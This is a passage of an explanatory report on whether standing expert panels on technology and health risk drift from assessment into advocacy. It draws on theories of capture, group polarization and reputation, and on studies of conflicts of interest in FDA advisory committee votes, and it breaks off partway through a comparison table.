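# Permanent Expert Panels on Technology Risk: Whether, How and Why They Drift from Assessment into Advocacy

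## What is a permanent expert panel, and what would count as drift?

A permanent expert panel, or standing panel, is a committee of outside specialists with a continuing mandate to advise a government or an international body. Such panels assess the safety of medicines, the harm from pollutants and the risks of new technologies. An ad hoc panel, by contrast, is set up to answer one question and dissolves after it reports.

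The World Health Organization (WHO) uses both permanent and ad hoc expert committees. Its permanent Expert Committee on Selection and Use of Essential Medicines dates from 1977. During the Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016, the WHO also convened an ad hoc group on how to rid aircraft of disease-carrying insects, which disbanded after giving its advice. *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* (Groux, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) gives both examples. According to *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the EU*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), permanent committees mostly serve long-term policy, while ad hoc ones usually meet a specific need with a clear remit and a limited time.

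Critics of standing panels often charge that members eventually stop weighing evidence and start arguing for what they want. More exactly, drift is a lasting shift in a panel's output from assessment towards advocacy that neither new evidence nor a changed mandate explains. Assessment means stating what the evidence shows, how certain it is and what would follow from different choices. Advocacy means arguing for a particular choice, whether openly or by selecting and framing evidence to favour it.

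### How panels are built

Every panel has an appointing authority, which is the minister, agency head or assembly that chooses and removes its members. It usually has a charter, the founding document that sets its purpose, its scope and the official it reports to. It also has a secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare the agenda, papers and drafts. Members tend to have other jobs and may meet only a few times a year, so the staff can do a large share of the work.

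Groux and colleagues classify panels along six dimensions: sector, level (subnational, national or supranational), permanence, target audience, autonomy, and whether their advice is descriptive or prescriptive. They define autonomy as distance from the people who will use the advice. The Council of Canadian Academies, which assesses evidence for the Canadian government, is fairly distant from its users. The government funds it and requests at least five assessments a year, but appoints only 4 of the 12 board members and has no contact with the scientific committee after making a request. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is close to its users. Governments appoint its members, and their representatives can change or delete parts of the report summaries.

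The table gives the ratings that Groux and colleagues assign to six bodies on the three dimensions that matter most for drift.

| Panel | Permanence | Autonomy | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Standing | Embedded | Descriptive |
| UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation | Standing | In between | Descriptive |
| GESAMP (UN-sponsored experts on marine pollution) | Standing | Arm's length | Mostly descriptive |
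| German Advisory Council on Global Change | Standing | Arm's length | Prescriptive |
| US Defense Science Board | Standing | Embedded | Indeterminate |
| Health Canada's advisory bodies | Ad hoc | In between | Prescriptive |

Standing panels appear in both the descriptive and the prescriptive rows, as do arm's-length panels. Groux and colleagues say that the sponsor often decides which kind of advice a panel will give when commissioning it, and that either choice has drawbacks. Officials may find purely descriptive advice of little use, while a panel that prescribes too freely may seem to intrude on their decisions. A recommendation in a report therefore does not by itself show that a panel has drifted. The German council, for example, recommends policies and may have done so from the start.

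### The US Federal Advisory Committee Act

The United States put its rules for such panels into a single statute in 1972. Under the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), a committee may not meet until its sponsor has filed a charter stating the committee's objectives, duties, expected cost and meeting frequency. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions to be performed, and neither the appointing authority nor any special interest may inappropriately influence the advice. Meetings are open to the public unless the president or the agency head gives written reasons for closing one. A federal officer must approve each meeting in advance and chair or attend it, and for most committees must also approve the agenda. A committee lapses after two years unless the president or official who created it renews it, or Congress has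 set a different term. The law does not cover committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates.

Many American standing panels are permanent only because someone keeps renewing them, and each renewal is a chance to rewrite the charter. Renewals can keep a panel going for decades. The State Department's council on overseas schools was 58 years old when the government closed it in 2025.

The federal government had 960 advisory committees in 2019, which cost about $373 million, according to Government Accountability Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making*. About half of such committees had a major scientific or technical component in 2008, according to the National Academies' *Science and Technology Appointments to Federal Advisory Committees*. Congress created more than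 580 of the current committees. From 1997 the government opened 47 committees and closed 39 a year on average, but in fiscal 2025 it closed about 160, roughly 15 percent of the total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*.

People disagree about what "fairly balanced" should mean for scientists. The National Academies' report argues that a balance of policy views may suit members chosen for their policy insight, but is the wrong criterion for members chosen for their technical knowledge. Judges still enforce the rule. In March 2026, one temporarily blocked new appointments to the federal vaccine panel on the grounds that they probably breached it, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

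### Where assessment ends

A Senate report, which the National Academies quote, warned as early as 1972 that an invitation to advise can "by subtle steps confer the power to regulate and legislate". The most widely used terms for those steps come from *The Honest Broker*, a book by the science policy scholar Roger Pielke.

Pielke describes four roles for an expert. Sheila Jasanoff, in a 2008 review for American Scientist, retells his example of a visitor who asks a local where to eat. A "pure scientist" only explains what a healthy diet contains. A "science arbiter" answers whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" describes all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose. Arbiters and brokers do what this section has called assessment.

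Pielke adds a fifth figure, the "stealth issue advocate", who pushes one option while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. In the restaurant case, this person would recite only nutritional facts, picked so that a single restaurant passes. Pielke objects to the concealment. The book's closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2007), calls open issue advocacy a noble role in any democracy, though one that threatens to crowd out the others.

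In a later online essay with the same title, Pielke argues that committees are better than individuals at arbitration and brokering, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant to a policy. He also writes that the most authoritative advisory bodies seem at times to be "seduced" into issue advocacy. That is close to saying that panels drift, but he doesn't count cases or compare a panel's early work with its later work, so his claim is better read as a hypothesis.

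Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, doubts that a line between assessment and advocacy exists before experts start advising. Her book *The Fifth Branch* (1990) examined the scientific advisers around US regulatory agencies. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she summarizes the book's main insight, which is that advisers and officials create the boundary between science and policy as they give and take advice.

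Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, argues that regulators want people who can weigh mixed and incomplete evidence and give a balanced opinion, and rarely want a fact that one discipline can supply. She calls the result "hybrid judgment", part technical and part normative. For example, a panel has to decide how much evidence to demand before it treats a chemical as a hazard. If it demands little, some harmless products will go off the market, and if it demands a lot, some people will fall ill while the studies accumulate. No experiment can determine which mistake is worse, so whoever sets the threshold makes a value judgment as part of the assessment. Jasanoff's standard for good advice is therefore "serviceable truth", which Jasanoff (2015), in *Serviceable Truths*, restates as knowledge that passes scientific tests and supports a reasoned decision, without sacrificing the interests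 of people at risk in pursuit of unattainable certainty.

In her review of *The Honest Broker*, Jasanoff uses this argument against Pielke. New knowledge turns what people once treated as a matter of taste, such as burning a lot of carbon, into something that facts constrain. Experts also sometimes serve the public by narrowing the options. Her example is Britain's 1984 Warnock report, which drew the limit for embryo research at 14 days and gave a bitter dispute a boundary that most sides could accept. That looks like issue advocacy on Pielke's definitions, but Jasanoff thinks it was a service.

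Jasanoff has the stronger argument about value-free advice. Nobody can measure drift as distance from pure science, because no working panel has ever practised pure science. But a reader can still compare a panel with its own earlier practice. If members apply one standard in their second year and a different one in their twelfth, the reader can ask why, whatever values shaped the first standard. Jasanoff and Pielke also agree more than their dispute suggests. Jasanoff wants advisers to disclose the limits of their information, and she objects to hiding ambiguity behind claims of certainty, which is much of what Pielke means by stealth.

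Jasanoff's work is also a reason to treat accusations of drift with caution. In a 1987 article on contested boundaries in policy-relevant science, she observed that scientists, officials and interest groups all have a stake in where the line between science and policy falls, and all use language that draws it. A company that accuses a panel of advocacy may therefore be doing so only because it dislikes the finding.

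### Five things that go by the name of drift

People who say that a panel has drifted may mean any of five things, and the evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

People who say a panel has drifted into advocacy may mean that its members vote for their own interests. A member with shares in a drug company, or a career built on one theory, could do that at the first meeting, so such votes show bias but don't show that the panel has changed. US agencies appoint some members as "representatives" to speak for a group, with no duty to disclose their finances. They appoint others as "special government employees", who must disclose financial conflicts and face criminal penalties for advising where they have a particular interest.

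Drift may mean that individual members change as they serve, becoming stricter, more lenient or more deferential to the staff. This is a change over time, but it doesn't necessarily affect what the panel publishes, because one member's shift can offset another's.

A panel's overall opinion can also shift without any member changing their mind, if dissenters leave and people who agree with the remaining members replace them.

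People sometimes complain that a panel's reports have gone from describing risks to recommending action. Of the five complaints, this is the closest to drift as defined above, because it concerns the panel's output. It is still an imperfect sign, since a sponsor may have asked for recommendations, and a report without them can still be advocacy if its writers left out studies that weakened their case.

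Finally, members may campaign outside the panel, in newspapers or in court. The UK government's *Code of practice* for a group of health and food committees treats any statement or report as belonging to the whole committee. A member's own article does not have that status. It may reveal an ideological interest and may somewhat reduce trust in the panel, but the panel can still write its reports as carefully as before.

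### What would show it

In a convincing case of drift, a panel with the same members, or at least the same mandate, looks at comparable evidence at two different times and produces different output, and the difference lasts. Three other explanations also have to be ruled out: that the members learned something, that the sponsor changed the question, or that the appointing authority changed the members.

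These are hard to tell apart. Suppose a health ministry sets up a standing panel of twelve experts on flame retardants in furniture. In year 1 the members report, with low confidence, that a certain chemical may be linked to thyroid disease. In year 6 they call the link likely and lay out four options (do nothing, label the furniture, lower the permitted dose, ban the chemical) with the expected effects of each. In year 11 they again call the link likely, and write that the ministry should ban the chemical.

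Learning, a changed question or new appointments could each produce this sequence of reports, which looks like a slide into advocacy. The panel's confidence about the harm did not change between year 6 and year 11, but its members may have learned about the remedies. New trials might have found, for example, that buyers ignore the labels and that a safer substitute resists fire equally well. Three of the four options would then look poor on the ministry's own aims, and Jasanoff defends this kind of narrowing. Alternatively, the ministry might have renewed the charter in year 8 and asked for a recommendation for the first time. Or a new minister might have replaced seven of the twelve members in year 9 with scientists who had already called for a ban. The panel's output would then have changed greatly because of the minister's appointments, not the panel's age.

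If the twelve members and the charter are the same, and no study since year 6 bears on either the harm or the remedies, the remaining explanation is drift. Drift could also take a form that a search for recommendations would miss. The year 11 report might never use the word "should", but drop the labelling option without comment and discuss only the studies of heavily exposed workers.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need documents that the reports may not include: every version of the charter, the letters requesting advice, the membership lists, the studies the members had, and the minutes. They can then apply the panel's year 1 rules for grading evidence to the year 11 studies. If the old rules yield the new conclusion about the harm, learning is enough to explain that part of the report. If they don't, the members changed the rules, and it matters whether they said so and gave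 a reason.

Whether a change in membership counts as drift depends partly on who chose the new members. When a minister imposes them, the change comes from outside the panel. When the secretariat or sitting members propose the successors and the minister only approves them, a narrowing membership may be how the panel drifts, and an analyst who excluded it as "changed appointments" would discard the evidence.

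American law requires much of this documentation. Committees must keep detailed minutes, file a new charter every two years if they are renewed, and send copies of their reports to the Library of Congress. Closed sessions are harder to study from outside, and open ones have become scarcer. Committees at the US health department held an average of 255 public meetings a year in the decade before 2025, and 91 in 2025.

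## Why might a panel drift, and which reasons depend on its being permanent?

Most theories of why a panel might drift come from research on other bodies, such as utility commissions, civil services and juries. They differ on which way a panel would drift, and only some depend on the panel being permanent. A sponsor who replaces a standing panel with an ad hoc one won't reduce drift if its cause affects both kinds.

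### Regulatory capture

Capture occurs when an outside group gets a public body to serve the group's interests. The best-known account is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler argued that an industry wants to use the government's power to compel people, which firms lack, to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. The firms that gain have a lot at stake, while each of the many people who pay loses too little to bother finding out about it. (He put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year.) The industry offers a political party votes and money in return for the rules it wants and political backing for the commissioners who apply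 them.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farms had more trucks, rail hauls were longer and roads were better. Those three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. Stigler conceded that a second test, on when states began to license occupations, gave weak results.

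An advisory panel can't compel anybody, so capturing one is worth less to an industry than capturing a regulatory commission, but a finding that a product is safe still has some value. Capture would normally make a panel lenient towards the companies it assesses, whereas the complaint is that panels turn into campaigners. But Stigler's argument extends beyond companies to any "group of like-minded people", and he counted universities among the industries skilled at obtaining public money. By that reasoning, a panel of researchers that keeps recommending more research in its own field is a mild case of capture.

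Stigler thought that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit from the start. On that theory, a panel would be biased from its first meeting, and an ad hoc panel would be just as exposed as a permanent one. The idea that public bodies are captured as they age is older. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, traces it to the political scientist Marver Bernstein, who wrote in 1955 that regulatory commissions have a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Posner objects that the metaphor suggests a body declines by itself, when Bernstein was describing firms taking it over.

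Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, gives a reason why age might matter. In his model, capture comes from repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency, which exchange a favour now for a favour later. A panel that dissolves after one report can't promise a later favour. But its members still have careers afterwards, and De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm can influence regulators through the prospect of a lucrative job, without any explicit agreement, once an industry has a norm of rewarding friendly ones. That could work on an ad hoc expert too. In Weingast's (1978) model, capture need not be permanent, because a captured agency can revive when the wider public begins to vote on the issue again.

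### Goal displacement

The sociologist Robert Merton (1957) described how a bureaucracy can decay without outside influence. It depends on reliable conduct, so it trains its staff to follow rules. The staff come to treat the rules as absolute and forget what they were for. Habits that generally make the organization efficient then cause it to fail in cases the rule-makers did not foresee. One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials held that he could not yet become a citizen because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence.

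Merton also explained why such organizations protect themselves. Officials who share a career and hardly compete develop a team spirit, and they often defend their entrenched interests against the public and their elected superiors. If a new minister slights them, they may withhold information or bring him more documents than he can read. Merton thought pride of craft probably explained more of this than self-interest did.

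He was not writing about scientific panels, so applying his idea to them extends it. A panel might keep a scheme for grading evidence long after the field has found a better one. It might also look for new hazards when its original topic runs out, particularly if its charter is coming up for renewal. Goal displacement pushes a panel towards familiar procedures and its own survival, and it becomes advocacy only when a particular policy would keep the panel in existence. It is also easy to miss, because a panel that applies the same standard in its second year and its twelfth looks admirably consistent, even if the standard no longer serves its purpose.

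This mechanism requires a standing body, but the conditions Merton blamed, such as lifelong tenure, pensions and promotion by seniority, apply much more to the secretariat than to scientists who visit a few times a year. Replacing members more often would leave most of the mechanism in place, and might strengthen it, since newcomers rely more on the staff. Ad hoc panels avoid only the institutional part, because specialists bring their own "trained incapacity" to any committee. Merton borrowed that term for skills that become blind spots when conditions change.

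### Group polarization

People who lean the same way tend to lean further after talking to each other. *The Law of Group Polarization*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), reviews two explanations, both with a lot of experimental support. One is social comparison. A member who wants to seem reasonably cautious learns that the others are more cautious than expected, and becomes more cautious to keep the same position relative to them. The other is a limited pool of arguments. If eight of twelve members suspect that a chemical is harmful, most of the arguments will point to harm, and members persuaded by them will move that way.

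In the early experiments of J.A.F. Stoner, groups of management students had to agree on questions such as the lowest odds of success at which someone should leave a secure job for a new company. Twelve of the thirteen groups took more risk than their median member had beforehand. In private, 39% of the students had also moved towards risk, 16% had moved towards caution and 45% had not changed. Later researchers produced shifts towards caution just as reliably by choosing questions on which people were cautious to begin with. Polarization therefore pushes a group further the way it already leans, and would make a complacent panel more complacent as well as an alarmed panel more alarmed.

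Group polarization can happen in a single meeting, so it affects ad hoc panels too. Sunstein suggests that a standing group would go further, moving a little at each meeting until its members held views more extreme than any of them had at the start. He calls this "only a thought experiment" and knew of no study of it. *Deliberative Trouble* restates the argument and adds the condition that the group meets without sustained exposure to competing views. Two other findings in Sunstein's review suggest that permanence matters. Polarization is stronger when dissenters leave, and when members like each other and feel that they share a fate, as long-serving colleagues may.

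Polarization is likely to be weaker among experts. Groups usually move towards the right answer on a factual question if one or two members know it. People's views shift least on questions they have thought about at length, and barely move on long-debated issues, because everybody has already heard the arguments. A standing panel could run out of new arguments in a few meetings and then stop polarizing. Sunstein says that nobody has adequately explained when groups stop polarizing, but he suspects that new members with new arguments often end the process.

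Balance also helps, since groups drawn equally from two opposed camps tend to converge. Sunstein cites a study of the federal appeals court in Washington, whose judges sit in small panels and are supposed to accept an agency's reading of the law if it is reasonable. When the judges in the majority had political grounds to dislike the agency's position, mixed panels still upheld it 62% of the time, but panels whose judges were all appointed by presidents of one party did so only 33% of the time. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to infer polarization from that gap, though he admits the evidence is not conclusive. A sponsor can mix the members of a standing panel as easily as those of an ad hoc one.

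### Protecting a reputation

An expert with no stake in a policy may still slant their advice to look well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model this as a game between an evaluator and an expert who cares only about the evaluator's opinion of their ability. The expert receives private evidence about the world and reports to the evaluator, who later learns the truth, compares it with the report and revises that opinion.

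Suppose everyone puts the chance that a chemical is harmless at 80%, and an expert has private evidence of a kind that points the right way 70% of the time. If that evidence points to harm, the expert's estimate of the chance of harm should rise from 20% to about 37%, by Bayes' rule. The chemical is still more likely to be harmless, so an expert who wants to turn out right reports "harmless", and the panel never learns of the new evidence.

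In the simplest version of the model, honest reporting is possible only if the prior probability lies between (1 − *a*)/2 and (1 + *a*)/2. Here *a* is the expert's expected ability, which ranges from 0 if the evidence is worthless to 1 if it is always right. If the evidence is right 70% of the time, *a* is 0.4, and the expert will report honestly only if the prior is between 30% and 70%. Experts are therefore least informative when prior opinion strongly favours one side, which is when a surprising report would be most useful.

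A companion paper, *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), allows evidence to vary in strength. At best, experts can then convey which way their evidence points, but not how strongly. If they advise in turn and hear what their predecessors said, they eventually stop adding information, and learning ends before anyone is sure of the answer. Real people may be less honest than the theory predicts. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment on games of this kind, misreporting was widespread even where honesty could have been an equilibrium.

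Experts are usually under pressure to lean towards what people already expect, which makes a panel slow to report bad news and slow to withdraw a warning once the field has accepted it. But experts who know their own ability may instead exaggerate if whoever is judging them expects them to report their overall belief rather than their raw evidence, because more able experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs.

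None of this requires a standing panel. The basic model has one report and one evaluation, and a scientist on an ad hoc panel also has a reputation to protect. Even the herding result would apply to a series of ad hoc panels if each panel read the previous one's report. Permanence matters mainly because members can be reappointed, which gives them a specific person to impress.

### Members who stay, and the successors they choose

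A panel can also change because of which members stay. Service takes time away from a member's own work, and the people most willing to give that time may be those who care most about the result. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models a civil service in which officials decide whether to acquire expertise and whether to stay, while a legislature decides how much discretion to give them. Only officials who care about policy value discretion, so they are the ones who acquire expertise and stay. In this model, the legislature therefore can't have officials who are both expert and neutral.

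Disappointment can have a similar effect. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) models a president who imposes policies that officials dislike. Some moderates resign, while officials with more extreme views may stay and wait for the next president. Panel members could face the same choice if a minister ignores their advice.

Some of this selection would happen even on a temporary panel. Rosenthal, Osborne and Turner (2000), in *Meetings with Costly Participation*, consider a single meeting that anyone may attend at a cost and that ends in a compromise among those present. Few people attend, and those who do hold extreme positions. Moderates can stay home because the compromise will probably be tolerable to them. Turner and Weninger (2005), in *Meetings with Costly Participation*, found this pattern in a clam fishery off the American east coast, where firms that preferred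 extreme policies were much more likely to attend the public meetings that set the rules. An ad hoc panel that relies on volunteers could therefore be lopsided from the start, and making the panel permanent adds repeated chances for members to leave.

These models predict strong views, but those views may fall on different sides. Rosenthal and colleagues find that the outcome is likely to be random when the compromise is the median position. A panel will tilt steadily only if members on one side stay longer than those on the other, or if the panel keeps recruiting from one side.

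Recruitment can tilt a panel even if nobody intends it to. A minister who needs a toxicologist asks the panel for names. The members suggest people whose work they know and respect, many of whom share their methods and their view of the evidence, and the minister, who has no better list, approves one. This can happen only on a permanent panel, because members of an ad hoc panel have no successors. Recruiting this way preserves whatever tilt the panel already has but doesn't determine its direction.

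An invented example shows how departures and replacements combine. At first, half of a panel's members advocate a certain policy. Each year 10% of the advocates and 20% of the others leave, and their replacements match the panel's mix before the departures. If the advocates' share is *s*, those who stay hold 0.9*s* of the seats. The vacancies are 0.1*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), or 0.2 − 0.1*s*, and advocates fill a fraction *s* of them. Next year's share is therefore 0.9*s* + *s*(0.2 − 0.1*s*), or *s*(1.1 − 0.1*s*). The table compares this case with three others.

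| Yearly departures | Successors match | Advocates at start | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of advocates, 20% of others | Current panel | 50% | 62% | 73% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% of advocates, 20% of others | Evenly split pool | 50% | 59% | 63% | 67% |
| 15% of everyone | Current panel | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 15% of everyone | Evenly split pool | 70% | 59% | 54% | 50% |

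When successors come from an evenly split pool, the advocates' share levels off at two thirds, because they stay for ten years on average and the others for five. A five-year cap on service would lower that limit to about 55%, since the advocates would then stay about nine months longer than the others. If successors instead match the panel's current mix, the same cap would slow the advocates' rise but not stop it.

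In the third row, length of service does not differ, yet the panel keeps its original tilt indefinitely. Who picks the successors therefore matters, as well as how long members serve. The figures are averages, and the share on a real panel of twelve would fluctuate much more, because replacing one member can move it by eight points. A small panel that chooses successors to match its current mix of views can become one-sided by chance, because nothing pulls it back towards the wider field.

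### How permanence could protect neutrality

The opposite theory holds that repeated service makes advice better and harder to influence, partly because members become more skilled. A new member of a drug panel may know the disease well, but not what the statute counts as adequate evidence, how companies usually present a weak trial, or why the panel rejected a similar drug four years ago. Few people will learn such things for a single report. An ad hoc panel still needs this knowledge, and will most likely get it from the sponsor's staff and the companies under review. Gailmard and Patty argue that security of tenure is one of the conditions that support an expert bureaucracy, although in their model it does so for officials who care about policy.

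Members with secure positions may also be harder to pressure. Before listing the faults of bureaucracy, Merton wrote that tenure and pensions are meant to let officials do their duty "without regard for extraneous pressures".

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007) offers a rival theory to capture. Its regulators want to decide well but also want to look competent to their peers and future employers. A regulated firm, which knows its true costs, threatens to publicize any decision that is wrongly tough on it and stays silent about any that is wrongly generous. Able regulators don't mind the threat, since exposure shows off their judgment. Less able ones are generous more often than they should be, because nobody will expose a generous mistake. Leaver argues that longer terms weaken the fear of exposure, because a regulator with years left to serve has less reason to worry about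 the next job. Capture theory predicts the opposite, on the grounds that a regulator who will serve for a long time is cheaper to bribe.

Leaver tested the two predictions on American state commissions that set electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, the commission ought to open a review and cut the utility's rates, which the utility would rather avoid. Commissions with longer terms opened more reviews. Going from five-year to six-year terms raised the probability of a review by about 12 percentage points when operating costs were at their lowest, and had no effect when they were at their highest. Each extra year was also associated with household bills about $20 a year lower. This is fairly strong evidence against the simple belief that long service leads to capture. But these commissioners make binding decisions and their terms differed by a year or so, so the evidence can't settle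 what happens to an adviser who serves for twenty years.

Concern for reputation may also protect a permanent panel against drift. Unlike an ad hoc panel, which will have dissolved, a standing panel may still be sitting when the truth about a drug or a chemical comes out, and its members may be more careful if they expect to answer for their mistakes. This is plausible when outcomes appear quickly and visibly, as when doctors start reporting a drug's side effects. The argument is much weaker for a small cancer risk that takes thirty years to appear, because the evaluator in these models has to learn the truth to judge the expert.

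A good reputation can also be misused. *Experts, conflicts of interest, and reputation for ability* models an expert with a stake in the decision, who becomes less truthful once their reputation passes a certain threshold because the decision maker is then easier to sway. A standing panel's prestige would protect its neutrality only if its members had little to gain from the outcome.

A permanent panel can be made up of scientists on two-year terms that the minister may choose not to renew. Those scientists have the strongest reason to say what the minister expects, and Leaver's argument for long terms does not apply to them. In the two-period version of Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an expert in the final period no longer has a reason to build a reputation and can report honestly. A scientist on one long, non-renewable term is close to that position with respect to the minister, but may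 still want to impress colleagues or future employers.

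## Do members of drug and medical panels vote for their own interests?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more than 30 committees of outside experts who advise it on whether drugs, vaccines and medical devices are safe and effective. These committees provide the best data on whether panel members vote for their own interests, because public transcripts show how each member voted and which members had a declared financial tie to a company involved. Researchers can compare how members with and without ties voted after hearing the same evidence.

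### How a meeting and a vote work

A typical FDA drug committee has 11 to 13 members, most of them physicians or scientists on four-year terms, according to the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013). A consumer representative and a patient representative usually vote too, while an industry representative attends without a vote. The FDA adds temporary members for single meetings when it needs particular expertise or has too few people. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) reports an average of seven standing and five temporary members at meetings about specific products, so these standing panels are partly ad hoc.

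The FDA schedules a meeting about two months ahead. The drug's maker, known as the sponsor, submits its analysis of the clinical trials, FDA staff write their own, and members have two or three weeks to read both. Before every meeting, members declare their investments, consulting fees, grants and similar interests, along with those of their spouses and employers. A cancer researcher has a conflict if her university takes money from the sponsor, even for work unrelated to hers. The staff can exclude a member with a conflict or grant a waiver, for instance if the committee needs that person's expertise.

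At the meeting, an official reads out the waivers. The sponsor and the FDA staff present their analyses, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses the drug and votes. Some votes are on whether the FDA should approve the drug, and others are separate votes on whether it is safe and whether it works. The vote doesn't bind the FDA, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) found that the agency followed its committees in most cases between 2010 and 2021, even as it consulted them less often.

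Most of the evidence on how conflicts of interest relate to votes is old. Before 2008, 70% to 90% of drug and vaccine meetings had at least one voting member with a conflict. A 2007 law capped the number of waivers that let members with conflicts take part, and the figure fell to 29% in 2008 and 3% in 2010. Congress lifted the cap in 2012, but from 2015 to 2024 no more than about 4% of participants received waivers in any year, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

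### Votes for the sponsor and votes for its rivals

In 2005 a committee weighed the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among members without conflicts. If the members with conflicts had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

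*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) cites that meeting and reports a wider test. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA in 2001 for fuller disclosure. The team compared how members with and without ties voted at each of the 76 drug meetings from 2001 to 2004 that had a yes-or-no vote on a particular product. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Members with ties to the sponsor were 26% less likely, but only 11 meetings had votes usable for that comparison, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 61% less likely to 39% more likely.

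A competitor usually loses when the FDA approves a rival drug, so the FDA concluded from this result that members tended to vote against their financial interests. It then paid a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to repeat the work on more meetings. In the resulting report, Ackerley and colleagues added vaccines and devices and extended the period to early 2008, which gave them 172 meetings. They found the same pattern, though weaker. In one test, they assumed that each member with a competitor tie was as likely to vote yes as the members without ties at the same meeting. On that assumption, members with competitor ties would have cast about 83 yes votes. They cast 95, more than chance would normally produce.

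Lurie and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to industry. This is more plausible than members voting against their own interests. A physician who consults for several companies probably thinks well of new drugs, and may have done so before being paid. The FDA also screens out ties to the sponsor more strictly, so the few members who still have them may be unusual.

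The financial stake in one vote is often small. The Searle Civil Justice Institute estimated that the median declared shareholding between 2002 and 2007 was about $15,000, so its owner would gain $750 if a favourable vote raised the share price by 5%. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) found that committee meetings had weak or undetectable effects on the share prices of the companies involved. A consulting relationship could be worth more, because a pleased client may keep paying.

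### What an odds ratio of 1.49 means

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used much more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. It separated members whose only tie was to the sponsor from members who also had ties to the sponsor's competitors. The study had outside funding from a source other than the US government.

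Pham-Kanter's results are odds ratios, which are easy to mistake for ratios of probabilities. The odds of a yes vote are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. Members without ties vote for the sponsor about 63% of the time on average, so their odds are 0.63 / 0.37, or 1.70. For members with ties only to the sponsor, the study found an odds ratio of 1.49, so their odds would be 1.70 × 1.49, or about 2.54. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, so such a member would vote for the sponsor about 72% of the time (2.54 / 3.54) instead of 63%.

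Members who sat on the sponsor's own advisory boards, and on no competitor's, had an odds ratio of 4.97. The same steps give odds of 8.46, or a probability of about 89%. This is the largest effect of a financial tie in any of the studies of members' votes, but the estimate is imprecise. Based on the published p-value of 0.005, the true ratio could plausibly be anything from about 1.6 to 15, which corresponds to a probability between 73% and 96%. A company is also likely to invite physicians who already believe in its drug, so the result does not prove that the board seat changed anyone's mind.

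Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, which would raise 63% to only 66%. Pham-Kanter could not distinguish this from no effect. One possible reason is that a vote that pleases one client may hurt another, so the incentives partly cancel out. Another is that someone whom many companies want to hire depends less on each of them. Such people may also be leading experts, who have more to lose from a reputation for bias.

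There may be no difference for those reasons to explain. The estimate of 1.16 has a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 1.75, which includes 1.49, and chance could easily have produced the gap between the two groups. The data show that members with ties only to the sponsor lean towards it, but not whether members with several ties lean less.

### Why the studies disagree

The Searle Civil Justice Institute found less cause for concern in 5,719 votes on drugs and vaccines from 1997 to 2012. Members with conflicts of interest voted for approval 64.9% of the time and members without them 62.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The institute, part of George Mason University's law school, paid for the study itself. Its board of overseers included a senior lawyer at Pfizer and the general counsel of GlaxoSmithKline, two of the largest drug companies. The institute argued that keeping well-qualified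 experts off committees because of their ties probably does society more harm than good.

The table compares the four studies. The ranges for the odds are approximate, because they are worked back from p-values.

| Study | Votes examined | Who paid or oversaw | Members with a sponsor tie, compared with members without | Outcomes that change without the members who had ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
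| Lurie and colleagues | 76 meetings, 2001–2004 | Public Citizen staff | 0.74 times as likely to vote for the drug (0.39 to 1.39) | None |
| Ackerley and colleagues | 172 meetings, 2001–2008 | FDA | 0.85 times as likely (0.66 to 1.10) | 7 of 139 |
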